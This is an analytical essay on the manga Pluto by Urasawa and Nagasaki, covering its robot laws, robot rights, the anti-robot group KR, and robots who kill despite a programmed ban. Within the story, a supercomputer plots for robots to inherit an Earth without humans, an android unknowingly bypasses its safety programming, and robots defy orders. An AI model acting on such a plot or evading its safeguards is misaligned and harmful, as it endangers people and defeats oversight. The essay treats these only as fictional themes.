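# Robot rights, anti-robot prejudice and the laws binding robots in Pluto, the manga co-written by Takashi Nagasaki

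## Takashi Nagasaki, Pluto and the world of the story

Naoki Urasawa drew the Japanese science-fiction manga *Pluto* and wrote it with Takashi Nagasaki. Shogakukan published its 65 chapters in the magazine *Big Comic Original* from September 2003 to April 2009 and collected them in eight volumes. The manga retells "The Greatest Robot on Earth", a 1964–65 story from *Astro Boy*, Osamu Tezuka's long-running comic about a robot boy named Atom. In the world of *Pluto*, robots marry, raise children, hold jobs and have rights under the International Robot Laws, which also forbid them to kill humans. The robot detective Gesicht has to find out who is murdering the most advanced robots on Earth and people who defended those laws.

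An eight-episode animated version came out on Netflix in October 2023. The manga remains the primary text, and the series departs from it in places. For example, one artificial mind contains six billion human personalities in the manga and 9.9 billion in the series.

### Nagasaki and the co-author credit

Nagasaki, born in 1956, joined Shogakukan as an editor in 1980. The company assigned him to Urasawa, then a beginner, and the two later made thrillers such as *Monster* and *20th Century Boys* together. Nagasaki became editor-in-chief of the magazine *Big Comic Spirits* in 1999 and left the company in 2001. He has since written manga and novels under his own name and several pen names, including Richard Woo.

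Editors of Japanese comics often help develop the plot and scenario, according to ComiPress' *Naoki Urasawa Talks about Relationship between Mangaka and Editors* (2006), a translated newspaper report of a public conversation between Urasawa and Nagasaki. Nagasaki kept doing this work as a freelancer, and people began to call him Urasawa's "producer". He was reluctant to use the word and said his workload was the same as an editor's. The critic Adam Wescott writes in Yatta-Tachi's *Billy Bat Vol. 1 Manga Review (Minor Spoilers)* that public awareness of Nagasaki grew steadily until *Pluto* listed him as co-author.

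That credit covers the story, not the drawing, and it varies by source. The copyright line with CBR's *Exploring Robot Crime in "Pluto"*, an interview with the manga's American editor, names Urasawa and his studio, Nagasaki, and Tezuka Productions, the company that manages Tezuka's work. Netflix's *Emotionally Charged Trailer Offers a Thrilling Glimpse into the 'PLUTO' Anime Adaptation* also credits both Urasawa and Nagasaki for the manga. But Anime News Network's listing for the last volume gives "Story & Art" to Urasawa alone and calls Nagasaki the producer. None of these credits shows which ideas were Urasawa's and which were Nagasaki's.

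In his general remarks about making manga, Nagasaki ranks the artist above the writer. At a 2017 lecture for aspiring manga writers, he compared comics with film, saying that the writer supplies the script, the editor produces, and the artist does everything else, from directing and acting to camera and music. He said a good artist can make a hit out of a boring scenario. In a 2018 interview, he called the artist the lead and the writer the supporting role. But he takes jobs on the condition that nobody else changes his scenarios, though he will change them himself if someone makes a good suggestion.

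He has said less about *Pluto* in particular. His best-known comment on working with Urasawa is that people take Urasawa for the pitcher and him for the catcher, when in fact he pitched and Urasawa batted. He was talking about *Billy Bat*, which the pair began in 2008, and Loo (2009), in *Naoki Urasawa, Editor Discuss Latest Work, Billy Bat*, reported that they worked differently on that series, so the remark can't be applied to *Pluto*. Wescott guesses that the heavy conspiracy plotting in *Billy Bat* comes from Nagasaki, which may be right, but the guess is based on the finished pages of a different series.

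Critics tend to make the opposite mistake and write as if Urasawa had worked alone. The essay Comic Pusher (2013) praises both men's writing but discusses the themes as Urasawa's. Much of the material, including Atom, his maker and the hunt for the great robots, comes from Tezuka, whose son supervised the adaptation. The ideas about robots in *Pluto* are the joint work of Urasawa and Nagasaki, based on Tezuka's story.

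### How the project began

In Tezuka's comic, Atom's date of birth is 7 April 2003. As the day approached, Urasawa thought of marking it with a short piece, and then suggested that somebody else attempt a long and serious version of "The Greatest Robot on Earth", his favourite *Astro Boy* story. He described his reluctance in a February 2009 interview that he and Nagasaki gave to the *Daily Yomiuri*, an English-language newspaper, and that a fan site reposted as Astro Boy World's *Pluto* (2009). He already had too much work and was rather afraid of the task, but everybody, including Nagasaki, kept telling him to do it. After a series of brainstorming sessions, Urasawa thought the idea was too good to give away.

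The two men and a Shogakukan editor took it to Tezuka Productions. Tezuka's son, Macoto Tezka, who spells the family name differently, politely refused. A new *Astro Boy* cartoon and other events were already under way for the birthday, and he did not want to seem to be cashing in. (According to Comic Pusher, he instead rejected Urasawa's plan for a homage in Tezuka's own style.) Urasawa asked for a meeting, and on 28 March 2003 he, Nagasaki and others showed Tezka rough sketches and explained the story. This time Tezka agreed, but he made Urasawa promise not to imitate Tezuka and asked him to rethink the character designs.

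That condition shaped the book. Tezuka drew rounded figures under the influence of Walt Disney. Burnham's encyclopedia article *Pluto* (2021) describes a world with roughly realistic physics in which a robot's looks follow its social standing, so many of the advanced models pass for human while servants look like machines. Urasawa and Nagasaki also changed the story. *Pluto Volume 8* (Anime UK News, 2012) describes the original as an adventure in which a robot called Pluto kills the world's strongest robots one after another in a contrived effort to be the best. They made it a murder mystery, with one of the intended victims as the detective. They still wanted readers to remember the source, and their message to American readers, as the editor told CBR, invites a comparison with Tezuka's version.

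### What Nagasaki has said about Pluto

In the *Yomiuri* interview, Nagasaki's one comment on making *Pluto* was "I won't do that again." Urasawa talked about the pressure of handling a work by Tezuka, whom Japanese readers call the God of Manga. He said one Tezuka fan kept telling him that Tezuka's fans would hate the result, and that he had only recently realised the fan was himself.

Nagasaki also wrote a postscript to the eighth and last volume. The Slings and Arrows' *Pluto*, a review of that volume, quotes Nagasaki recalling that he and Urasawa asked themselves what Tezuka would have focused on if he were still alive, and war came to mind at once. Nagasaki thought Tezuka was trying to say that Atom was "the first robot in history to understand the meaninglessness of war". Urasawa had told the *Yomiuri* much the same thing. He first read the story at about the age of four, and to him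 it was about the emptiness of war, not about a good robot beating bad ones.

In the interview and the quoted passage, Nagasaki gives no view on artificial intelligence or on whether real robots should have rights. The only idea he puts forward is about war. He presents it as one he and Urasawa reached together, and he attributes it to Tezuka.

### The world and its war

Each robot in *Pluto* has a removable memory chip that records what it sees and hears and, as The Slings and Arrows explains, what it thinks and feels. A robot that inserts another robot's chip relives that robot's experience in full. Robot memories never fade, though they can be deleted. In the animated series, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Pluto [tv]*, a robot that works as a giant machine may have a humanlike body for its free time.

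The seven great robots stand above the ordinary robots, and each is powerful enough to serve as a weapon of mass destruction. Gesicht is a detective with Europol, the European police agency. He looks like a middle-aged German and lives with his wife Helena, who is also a robot. Atom lives in Japan and passes for a small boy, even to sensors. Mont Blanc is a Swiss mountain guide, and North No. 2 is a Scottish fighting machine that became a butler. Brando of Turkey and Hercules of Greece compete as robot wrestlers, and Epsilon runs a home for war orphans in Australia.

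Three scientists matter as much to the story as the robots. Professor Tenma, the leading authority on artificial intelligence, built Atom to replace his dead son, then rejected him because no copy could ease his grief. Professor Ochanomizu, the head of Japan's Ministry of Science, took Atom in and built him a sister, Uran, who can sense the emotions of others. Professor Abullah held the equivalent post in Persia.

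They are connected by the 39th Central Asian War, which ended some years before the story opens. The United States of Thracia, the story's version of America, accused Persia of building robots of mass destruction. The United Nations sent a team of inspectors, the Bora Survey Group, which included Ochanomizu. They found no weapons, but they did find a mass of junked robots, the failed prototypes of a machine that Abullah was developing to turn the Persian desert green. Thracia and its allies invaded anyway. Readers in 2003 would have recognized the resemblance to the Iraq War.

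Six of the seven great robots took part in the war. Atom served towards the end as a peace ambassador, and Epsilon refused to go. The robots believe that they have come to free the Persians from oppression, and they win by destroying many thousands of other robots. In Netflix's trailer, Mont Blanc looks over a ruined battlefield and wonders what they are doing there if the cause was just. The war killed Abullah's family and destroyed most of his body.

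### The plot

The manga opens with the deaths of Mont Blanc in Switzerland and Bernard Lanke, a defender of the robot laws, in Germany. The killer has fixed makeshift horns to both victims' heads. Gesicht consults Brau 1589, an imprisoned robot who is officially the only one to have murdered a human. Brau connects the horns with Pluto, the Roman god of death, and predicts that the other great robots will be next. North No. 2 dies, then Brando. In Japan someone murders Junichiro Tasaki, the creator of the robot laws, and Atom learns that Tasaki and Lanke had both served on the Bora Survey Group. Someone is taking revenge on the robots that fought in the war and the inspectors who failed to prevent it. Pluto, a huge horned robot that can command the weather, defeats Atom and leaves him in a sleep from which Ochanomizu cannot wake him. Pluto also defeats Hercules. Meanwhile, Gesicht has to protect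 Adolf Haas, a member of the anti-robot group KR, and slowly remembers killing Haas's brother, a memory Europol had erased.

Gesicht traces Pluto to Sahad, a gentle robot whom Abullah made to bring plants to the desert and treated as a son. After the war Abullah put Sahad's mind into a body built for killing. Gesicht overpowers Pluto but, knowing that Sahad is inside, disobeys Europol's order to destroy him. He resigns and plans a long-postponed holiday with Helena, but a robot child sent by Abullah soon kills him. Abullah himself turns out to be a machine. Before the war, the human Abullah and Tenma had built a robot with a perfect artificial mind and loaded it with the records of all six billion people on Earth, but it would not wake. It needed what the story calls an emotional bias, a strong emotion such as hatred that would tip its finely balanced mind into consciousness. The dying Abullah's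 hatred supplied one, and the robot woke up believing that it was him. Epsilon beats Pluto once and spares him. When they meet again, Pluto begs to be killed, Epsilon hesitates, and Pluto destroys him.

Helena has given her husband's memory chip to Tenma, who uses the hatred stored in it to wake Atom. By then Abullah has moved into Bora, a machine that can manipulate the Earth itself, and plans to set off an antiproton bomb in the volcanic caldera under Thracia's Eden National Park, which would wipe out humankind. Atom flies there and fights Pluto briefly before the two make peace, but they fail to disarm the bomb. Pluto throws Atom clear and sacrifices himself to freeze the exploding caldera. Dr Roosevelt, a Thracian supercomputer that speaks through a teddy bear, is behind much of this and wants robots to inherit an Earth without people. In the series, Brau 1589 escapes from prison and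 kills him.

### Robot laws before Pluto

The rule that a robot must not hurt people is older than *Astro Boy*. The American writer Isaac Asimov formulated his Three Laws of Robotics in 1942. Under the First Law, a robot must not harm a human or, by failing to act, let a human come to harm. Under the Second, as worded in Zona-M's *It seems we need four more Asimov's laws* (2020), it must obey human orders unless an order would break the First Law. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two.

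Because the laws are ranked, a robot has to refuse an order to kill, and it has to let itself be destroyed if that will save someone. The clause about inaction can also require a robot to interrupt a task. In an example from HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), a robot on its way to buy milk may not simply carry on past a child in mortal danger. Asimov also saw that the First Law doesn't stop robots from causing harm unknowingly. In his novel *The Naked Sun*, one robot poisons an arrow without knowing that the substance is poison, and another hands the arrow to a boy.

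Tezuka gave *Astro Boy* its own robot law, with ten articles. Robots must serve humankind and never injure or kill a human. Other articles resemble family law or border control, requiring a robot to call its maker "father" and forbidding it to go abroad or change its face without permission. Unlike Asimov's laws, which engineers build into a machine, Tezuka's are legislation for a class of residents whom the state doesn't quite trust.

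Tezuka's own robot laws require robots to serve. That makes it hard to defend a cultural contrast that people who work on robots sometimes draw between the West, where robots exist to serve, and Japan, where Atom replaces a lost son and goes to school like any other child.

Urasawa and Nagasaki kept the ban on killing, which in *Pluto* is both law and programming. They paired it with a grant of equal rights, which has no counterpart in Asimov's three laws. They also changed what it means for a robot to be unable to do wrong. According to SF Encyclopedia, the 1963–66 *Astro Boy* television series includes a remark that Atom cannot count as human because he is incapable of evil. In *Pluto*, Tenma believes that an artificial brain reaches perfection when it becomes capable of error.

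## What the law gives robots, and who wants it abolished

The International Robot Laws contain both the rights and the ban on killing, which is Article 13. Simon & Schuster's page for the fifth volume quotes the article as "A robot may not harm or kill a human being." Cinema Daily US quotes a slightly different version from the animated series: "A robot shall not be able to hurt or kill humans." The first wording forbids an act, as a criminal code does, while the second is closer to a safety standard because it limits what kind of machine manufacturers may build. The difference may only be a matter of translation, and in the story the ban is both law and programming.

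A robot that couldn't kill would need no law against killing, so having both the law and the programming suggests that somebody doubted the programming. Park (2019), in *Futuristic Reflection on the Aftermath of Humanity*, reads the rule as a sign of humans' fear that the robots they build for their own convenience will outgrow and threaten them. According to SF Encyclopedia, the programming also helps people accept robots. If so, the robots' rights depend on the ban, at least politically, and anyone who could show that a robot had killed would have a strong argument for taking those rights away.

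### The rights, their author and their defender

The rights are harder to establish than the ban. Park, who cites the manga act by act, reports that the law protects robots' rights, that robots serve as judges, and that schools teach robot history in the regular curriculum. The Slings and Arrows, in a review of the third volume, calls robots "full citizens", and Kotaku Australia says they also have a right to start a family. Both reviews fairly describe how robots live in the story, but neither quotes a legal provision on citizenship or marriage.

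Junichiro Tasaki, a legal scholar, wrote the robot laws. Bernard Lanke, who died in Düsseldorf at 42, was a key member of a movement to preserve them, according to Astro Boy Online's *PLUTO 001*, a summary of the first volume. Robots already have rights when the story opens, and the movement exists because other people want to repeal them. ArtReview's *Robot Rights and Android Dreams* calls the murdered humans rights activists who helped to secure the robots' liberty. Tasaki and Lanke roughly fit that description, but they were killed because they had served on the Bora Survey Group.

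It is unclear how old the laws are. Kotaku Australia dates them to after the 39th Central Asian War, which ended about four years before the story opens. That would leave very little time for a robot to become a judge or for schools to start teaching robot history. The Conversation describes robots gaining rights gradually, which fits the rest of the story better.

### Comparison with Asimov's laws

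In May 2024 the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology* published Savannah Thorneberry's *Pluto: Exploring Robotics Law Through the Lens of Science Fiction*. Thorneberry correctly notes that the International Robot Laws both bind robots and grant them rights. She then says they align with Asimov's Three Laws, although those grant no rights. For this she cites a blog post about *Pluto*, not the manga.

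The code resembles Asimov's laws only in its ban on killing. Article 13 is similar to the first half of his First Law, but its number shows that the code has at least thirteen articles. The quoted wording also omits Asimov's clause about inaction, so it doesn't require a robot to rescue anyone.

Asimov's duty to obey is hard to find in the story. Epsilon refuses to go to war, and Gesicht refuses Europol's order to destroy Pluto. A defender of Thorneberry's reading could answer that Asimov's robots may also refuse an order if obeying it would harm a human, and the war certainly harmed humans. North No. 2's disobedience is a better example. He works as a butler for Paul Duncan, a blind composer who dislikes robots. Duncan repeatedly orders him to stop playing the piano and then fires him, but North No. 2 goes on playing because he wants to learn. Asimov's Second Law would require him to stop,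 since stopping would harm nobody.

Park makes a similar mistake, treating the ban as the first article of the code and tracing it to Asimov. Baba (2007), writing while the manga was still running, was more accurate. He argued that *Pluto* portrays a society that has gone beyond Asimov's laws, because those laws treat machines as convenient tools. A code for tools needs a rule about obedience, but robots in *Pluto* have careers to lose. Hayes (2022), in *Book Review*, recounts that when Hercules "borrows" a military battle suit, he knows the offence could end his career.

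Thorneberry also discusses real legislation as it stood in spring 2024. The United States had no federal law specifically about AI and robotics, though at least 25 states had introduced AI bills during 2023. The European Union had just adopted its AI Act, which she presents as an attempt to put human control first. She mentions no law that gives machines rights, so her parallel with *Pluto* covers only the part of the code that restrains robots.

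### Rights in daily life

Early in the manga, Gesicht books a holiday for himself and Helena. The travel agent asks whether they are both robots. Gesicht says yes and asks if there is a problem. The agent, who is also a robot, says there isn't and explains that more robots are travelling these days. Park quotes the exchange to show how hard it has become to tell robots from people. It also shows that Gesicht half expects trouble, presumably because he has had it before.

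Robots in the story form families. Gesicht and Helena once adopted a robot boy. Brando and his robot wife are raising five human children, so this society trusts robots to bring up humans. The Conversation lists robots working as nannies, butlers, architects and detectives. A robot has also become a judge, so humans have probably had to accept its rulings.

The death of Robby, a robot policeman with a human partner, shows how far these rights extend in practice. A drug user trying to avoid arrest attacks the pair and smashes Robby. Gesicht catches the man and calls on Robby's wife to break the news, as a police officer would with any widow. But Robby's body goes out with the rubbish once the crime lab has finished with it. Thorneberry notes that in the series, a human rubbish collector calls the remains "junk", and Gesicht is visibly angry. He takes Robby's memory chip to the widow, who asks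 him to insert it into her so that she can see what her husband saw.

Robby has a next of kin, yet nobody thinks of burying him. But people loved Mont Blanc, and volunteers build the site for his memorial service. How humans treat a dead robot seems to depend on how fond of him they were, which protects robots less well than a right would.

Living robots put up with insults. Burnham points out that Superintendent Tawashi of the Tokyo police constantly abuses Atom for being a robot while Atom is helping his department with a murder case. The victim is Tasaki, who gave robots their legal standing. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, Atom outdoes an entire police squad at a crime scene.

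The war exposed a more serious gap, because Article 13 protects only humans. TV Tropes reports that, by Hercules's account, Mont Blanc destroyed more than 3,000 robots in a single battle. None of those deaths broke the ban on killing. In peacetime, destroying a robot child is a crime, but the governments that sent the great robots to Persia assumed the robots wouldn't mind fighting. Epsilon did mind, and people called him a coward, much as they might a human who refused to serve.

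Some sources say the robots have equal rights, while others, like The Conversation, call them "second-class citizens", because the former are describing their legal status and the latter their treatment. But "equal" is generous even for their legal status. Europol erased some of Gesicht's memories without telling him. Loveridge, in *Pluto Episodes 4-5*, says it did so to protect its investment. It is unclear whether the law allows the erasure, but an employer could not do this to a human detective.

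### Citizens who count as weapons

A separate agreement, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Mass Destruction Robots, deals with robots as weapons. According to Park, Darius XIV, the king of Persia, had invaded neighbouring countries with an advanced robot army, and President Alexander of Thracia responded with the treaty. After the United Nations endorsed it, Alexander made the accusation against Persia that led to the Bora Survey Group's inspection.

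The Slings and Arrows describes the group as scientists, politicians and military experts who advised Western nations to attack Persia. The claim about their advice is probably a mistake, since Burnham, Park and SF Encyclopedia all say the inspectors found no weapons, and it is hard to see what else they could have based such advice on. ArtReview compares the scientists' position with that of David Kelly, the British weapons expert who died in 2003 amid the dispute over the case for invading Iraq.

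The treaty and the International Robot Laws start from incompatible ideas of what a robot is. The treaty treats robots as weapons that a state may not possess and that inspectors may search for, while the laws treat them as individuals with jobs and families. Tasaki wrote the laws that gave robots their standing, then went to Persia to look for robots as contraband. Lanke, who defended those laws, went with him.

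Good conduct doesn't keep a robot out of the second category, because the treaty concerns a robot's capabilities rather than its actions, which Article 13 covers. Officials class all seven great robots as robots of mass destruction, including Epsilon, who never fought in the war, and Atom, who goes to school. According to TV Tropes, this has less to do with their raw power than with their effect on the balance of power between countries.

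Thracia's behaviour supports that explanation and suggests that it objects only to other countries having robot weapons. According to SF Encyclopedia, its president regarded the seven as foreign weapons and wanted them dead, although most of them had fought on his side. Yet Loveridge points out that Thracia keeps calling Professor Ochanomizu to press for more robots built as weapons.

### KR and its campaign

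KR wants to abolish robots' legal rights. Its members meet in secret, in white robes and pointed hoods, and call for death to machines. Accounts of its aims differ. Douresseaux (2009) describes a right-wing group opposed to civil rights for robots, and Anime News Network reports its view that the work of human society is best left to humans. Hayes says it wants to eradicate every robot, while Loveridge, in *Pluto Episode 3*, says it wants to eliminate or subjugate them. Eradication and subjugation would both require abolishing robots' rights first, and both rest on what Burnham calls a certainty of human superiority.

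The group has already killed for this, arranging the murder of the world's first robot judge, who owed the post to the new legal order and had the power to apply the law. Kotaku Australia describes Klan-like groups lynching robots and spreading propaganda through the media. The Slings and Arrows mentions copycat attacks on robots as the hate groups begin their campaign.

KR has a cleverer plan for the detective Gesicht, which according to Burnham is to ruin him in the media and so turn the public against robots in general. When one of its members, Adolf Haas, brings evidence that Gesicht killed his brother three years earlier and asks for help finding and destroying him, KR tells Haas to take no action and leave the matter to the group.

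The plan makes sense because Article 13 bans robots from killing people. Destroying a famous detective might win robots some sympathy, but by exposing him, KR could tell people that the safeguard that made them comfortable with robots had failed and that Europol had hidden the failure. That is KR's best argument for abolishing the rights that the same code gives robots.

KR worries that any rash move by Haas will expose the fact that his brother had been murdering robot children. By KR's own beliefs this shouldn't matter much, since the victims were machines, but the group evidently expects ordinary people to be horrified. Public opinion must have moved a long way towards the robots if even their worst enemies take it into account.

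### Adolf Haas

Haas is a German trader with a wife and a son. He has no robot housemaid, and his family lives among traditional houses surrounded by high-tech towers. The publisher calls resistance to advanced robots "inevitable" in its description of volume 3, but Haas has particular reasons for hating them.

When Adolf was a child, a robotic assembly line took his father's job and left the family destitute. His father stole a football for his two boys, and a robot arrested him for it. Manga Bookshelf (2009) describes Adolf watching his father being driven to suicide. Later his brother killed a robot to steal a tablet computer, and Adolf used the tablet to study his way out of poverty. He therefore owes his comfortable adult life partly to a crime against a robot, which may make it harder for him to think of robots as victims.

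Loveridge compares Haas's resentment with that of the Luddites, the English textile workers who began breaking machinery in November 1811. She argues that in both cases the real fault lay with the owners who decided to save on labour, and she reads Haas's bigotry as a misdirected complaint against the system that made his father obsolete. She also acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because KR's victims, unlike the stocking frames the Luddites smashed, are sentient and have families. The robots on the assembly line did not choose to replace anyone, and the robot policeman was enforcing a law against theft that applied to everybody.

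Three years after his brother's death, Haas goes to claim the body, which the authorities have been holding all that time. A weapon that few robots can use has almost pulverised it. He searches the records and finds only one reported use of such a weapon since the war, by Gesicht the night before. Haas is an unusual bigot because his suspicion of Gesicht is correct, even though his belief about robots in general is false.

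KR cares far more about the accusation than about him. Because he won't wait for his revenge, he endangers the plan, and the group decides to kill him. Although KR was founded on the belief that humans are superior, it is ready to murder him, and his wife and son if necessary, to protect its case that robots are dangerous. After the first attempt on his life, Europol takes Gesicht off the Pluto investigation and assigns him to guard the family.

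Haas first tries to get rid of Gesicht, his bodyguard. He shows him a video linking Darius XIV to the murders of the Bora Survey Group's members, which helps the investigation. He also plans to kill Gesicht, but can't bring himself to do it. When he realises that he can't escape KR, he confesses and says that he doesn't care about his own life as long as Gesicht saves his family. The review blog Lost in Anime calls hate a luxury that Haas can't afford, and by this point Gesicht is the only one protecting his son from KR.

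During KR's second attempt, Gesicht saves them by taking a blast from a cluster cannon, which is powerful enough to damage even his body. Afterwards he asks Haas how a person stops hating, because he still hates Haas's brother. Haas, in tears, says he doesn't know, but that he no longer wants to hate Gesicht.

He changes because Gesicht saves him despite having good reason not to. No argument about equal rights has changed his mind, and he never says he was wrong about robots as a group. This is believable as a story about one man, but it isn't much of a remedy for prejudice, because it requires the hated robot to do something heroic first. The blast during the rescue also weakens Gesicht's armour, which gives way when the robot child later shoots him.

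## Robots that kill humans: Brau 1589, Gesicht and the failure of the ban

Brau 1589 murdered a human eight years before the story opens, and officially no other robot has ever done so. His wrecked body lies in the Artificial Intelligence Correctional Facility. According to TV Tropes, the authorities didn't dare to move it, so they built the prison around it, with warning signs, checkpoints and barriers. An electrified spear pins him in place, and he says that pulling it out would kill him. He also gives off magnetic waves that scramble the minds of ordinary robots. He is notorious for killing the human, though four robots had also died from going near him before the story begins.

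In a passage that Park quotes, Brau laughs at the prison barricade and tells Gesicht that, despite their high-tech security, "the humans are terrified without silly precautions like this". Brau can barely move, so he is probably right that the barriers are mostly there to calm people. An officer at the prison isn't sure whether Gesicht is a robot and grumbles that it's hard to tell nowadays. Gesicht tells him that humans make lots of unnecessary movements.

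On this first visit, Gesicht asks what motive a robot could have for killing a human. Critics often compare the scene with *The Silence of the Lambs*, the 1991 film in which a trainee FBI agent consults an imprisoned murderer. Gesicht returns in Act 15 (chapter 15), and the two robots exchange memory chips. The Comics Journal's *Pluto and Doubling* describes how Brau recognizes that some of the memories in Gesicht's chip are false and finds a killing that Gesicht doesn't know he committed.

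Lost in Anime's *Pluto 08 End and Series Review* (2023) names Brau and Dr Roosevelt as the two major characters who weren't in Tezuka's original. That is true of "The Greatest Robot on Earth", but Astro Boy Wiki identifies Brau as a reworking of the Blue Knight, another *Astro Boy* character who in one version leads his followers into space to found a robot nation. Astro Boy Online reports that nobody could find out why Brau killed, so the connection to the Blue Knight doesn't establish that he also did it for a cause.

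### "There was no defect"

In Act 10, Ochanomizu tells Atom that Brau is the only precedent for a robot committing murder. Atom asks, "Is that really true?" and says he was wondering where the defect in Brau's AI was. Ochanomizu replies, "There was no defect... He was perfect..." Atom can't see how a perfect robot could kill a human, and asks whether that is what it means to be human.

Ochanomizu's answer rules out a malfunction, which would have been more comforting because engineers could have looked for the same fault in other robots and repaired it. Without a fault to look for, they have no test that separates a safe robot from Brau. According to TV Tropes, he is still alive because the authorities keep searching for an error, afraid of what it would mean if there were none.

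The examiners found no defect, but they could have missed one, especially if they were looking for a broken part and the cause was something Brau felt or believed. Ochanomizu goes beyond their findings when he calls Brau perfect. Either way, Brau's motive remains unexplained. A reader's review on Waifora observes that Brau never treats the killing as a mistake, which suggests that he chose to do it.

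Atom may have had a reason to doubt the official account. Two acts earlier, he borrowed Gesicht's memory chip, then excused himself and went to the bathroom. According to TV Tropes, he went there to cry because he had seen the truth behind Gesicht's bad dreams.

### Brau and Dr Roosevelt

Brau leaves his prison at the end of the story. By then Atom and Pluto have prevented the eruption, but according to TV Tropes' *Awesome / Pluto*, no evidence ties Dr Roosevelt or President Alexander of Thracia to the plot, and both are going to escape punishment. Brau finds them and, in Waifora's description of the manga, throws a sharp, arrow-like object at the supercomputer. TV Tropes says this is the spear from his own body, so either he gave up his life to throw it or he had been lying about the spear.

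Accounts differ on whether Brau kills President Alexander. The Review Geek's series recap says that Brau chokes him to death, while TV Tropes says that Brau spares him and kills only Roosevelt. SF Encyclopedia mentions only Roosevelt's death, so the recap is probably mistaken. The recap also says that Roosevelt first invites Brau to help him create a new world, and Brau refuses. Brau, the robot humans fear most, thus rejects a future without humans. He also doesn't break Article 13 again, because his victim is a machine.

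Waifora's reviewer struggles to fit this last act of violence into a story that condemns hatred. The reviewer has a point, since Brau, unlike Atom and Gesicht, does not spare his enemy. But nobody else was going to stop Roosevelt, and it isn't clear that Brau hates him.

### Gesicht's crime and the false record

Gesicht's motive for killing is easy to understand. In The Review Geek's recap, Gesicht finds a rubbish collector about to crush a damaged robot child, still alive in a heap of scrap. The man offers to sell him the child for 500 zeus. Gesicht and Helena adopt the boy and name him Robita. Adolf Haas's brother later kidnaps and destroys the boy.

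According to Comic Pusher, Gesicht learned of the murder only moments before he found the murderer lying in front of him. Gesicht killed him with the cannon built into his arm. Comic Pusher says that he did it "in cold blood" but also calls it a "flash reaction", which fits the timing better. TV Tropes notes that Haas's wife insists a robot could not have acted out of hatred, and that the next scene cuts to Brau, who says that Gesicht could and did.

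Europol erased Gesicht's memories of the killing and of his son, and altered Helena's memory too. The Comics Journal reports that the couple remember spending the missing time on holiday in Spain, and have photographs of themselves among sunflowers. Gesicht becomes suspicious in Act 13, when he books a trip to Japan and discovers that he once booked another and cancelled it.

Elsewhere in the story, robots are given a choice about losing their memories. Gesicht offers to delete some of Robby's widow's data, and she begs him not to. After Gesicht's death, his creator, Professor Hoffman, makes Helena the same offer. She says she doesn't want to lose a single memory of her husband. She doesn't know that Europol has already taken her memories of their son. In the series she asks Atom what is missing. He won't tell her, and she knows he is lying to protect her.

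The official record, which Europol falsified, is therefore wrong to name Brau as the only robot to have murdered a human. Ochanomizu presumably believes the record when he repeats it to Atom.

A trial would have forced a court to decide whether to treat Gesicht as a person or a machine. It might have convicted him as a father who killed his son's murderer minutes after learning of the crime, but taken his grief into account. If it treated him as a machine whose safety programming had failed, it would have had to decide whether to let him keep working, or even keep existing. Europol avoided these decisions and sent him back to work with the same cannon in his arm.

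By covering up Gesicht's case, Europol also withheld scientific evidence from investigators. They had spent years trying to understand Brau, a killer with no known motive, and Gesicht was a second killer whose motive was obvious. The cover-up also left KR a scandal to exploit.

### Pluto and Abullah

Pluto kills because someone else forces him to. He keeps Sahad's love of flowers, and in Tokyo he borrows an empty robot body, lives in a park like a vagrant, paints flowers for Uran and makes real ones grow. According to TV Tropes, he makes the killing bearable by telling himself that the robots he destroyed wanted to die. Even so, he begs Epsilon to kill him.

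Pluto may never have broken the ban. Park holds him responsible for murdering the human inspectors as well as the robots, but TV Tropes attributes the human deaths to Abullah. Robby's memory chip, from the first volume, supports this. It recorded an apparently human figure in the air near where Lanke died, and Abullah registers as human on sensors. If Abullah killed the inspectors, Pluto killed only robots, which Article 13 doesn't protect.

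Abullah gets around the ban because he believes he is human and so doesn't think a rule for robots applies to him. TV Tropes argues that this belief freed him from his programming. Like the robots in *The Naked Sun*, he does harm through ignorance, but in his case he doesn't know that he is a robot.

People in the story generally assume that robots can't lie, although the most advanced ones do. Tenma tells Abullah that the best artificial mind can even lie to itself. He explains that the real Abullah is dead, and that Goji, a scientist whom Abullah believes to be a colleague, is Abullah's second personality. He made Pluto as Abullah and Bora as Goji. Abullah refuses to believe this, even while his face changes into those of the dead robots, and then goes ahead with his plan.

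In *Pluto GN 8*, a review of the last volume, Santos finds the explanation for Abullah "just barely believable". The plot twist is hard to believe, but the weakness it exposes in the ban is more plausible, because a rule for robots can only restrain a robot that knows it is one.

Dr Roosevelt may be a simpler case. TV Tropes suggests that Thracia broke the law by building him without the ban. If so, he had no programming to overcome, and the law failed because a powerful government ignored it.

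### Tenma's theory of emotional bias

Tenma's theory would explain why the most advanced robots are the ones that break the rules. It starts with a robot that had six billion personalities and wouldn't wake. Its covered face kept changing from one person's to another's, and Tenma strongly advised the human Abullah not to look.

TV Tropes attributes the failure to hardware that couldn't keep up with so many personalities, in which case a faster machine might have woken. SF Encyclopedia says that the robot couldn't choose one. Tenma's theory depends on the second explanation. If a mind contains everybody and has no reason to prefer being any one of them, faster hardware won't wake it, but something that pushes it towards one personality will.

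The emotional bias has to be strong enough to tip the mind towards one personality, and Tenma believes that only painful emotions are strong enough. According to Comic Pusher, Tenma warned at a conference in Kimberley that robots could evolve only through sadness, anger, hatred and pain.

Tenma's theory creates a problem for the ban. According to TV Tropes, one of the safeguards against robots harming people is a device in every robot that dampens its emotions, but a strong enough emotion can overwhelm it. If Tenma is right, the most complex minds can wake only with the kind of emotion the device is meant to suppress. Engineers then couldn't make a robot with the most advanced mind possible reliably safe. The theory would also explain why nobody found a fault in Brau, although nobody has shown that he hated his victim.

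Tenma first tested the idea during the war. Two robots brought him the dying Abullah's last message and a chip containing part of his mind. Tenma installed the chip in the sleeping robot while bombs fell nearby and equipment malfunctioned, and the robot woke up as Abullah.

The second test is Atom, into whom Tenma inserts Gesicht's memory chip. Ochanomizu fears that Gesicht died full of hatred and that Atom now has nothing else in his mind. At first he seems right. Atom wakes, writes the formula for an antiproton bomb all over the walls and smashes his way out of the room. Ochanomizu finds him outside with a snail, which Atom sets down gently. Atom had done the same earlier, when Gesicht first picked him out from a group of schoolchildren, and the gesture convinces Ochanomizu that Atom has recovered.

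The real test comes when he meets Pluto again. He tears off one of Pluto's arms and both horns, and is about to destroy Pluto when he remembers Gesicht's last thought, that "nothing comes of hatred". He stops, and both robots weep.

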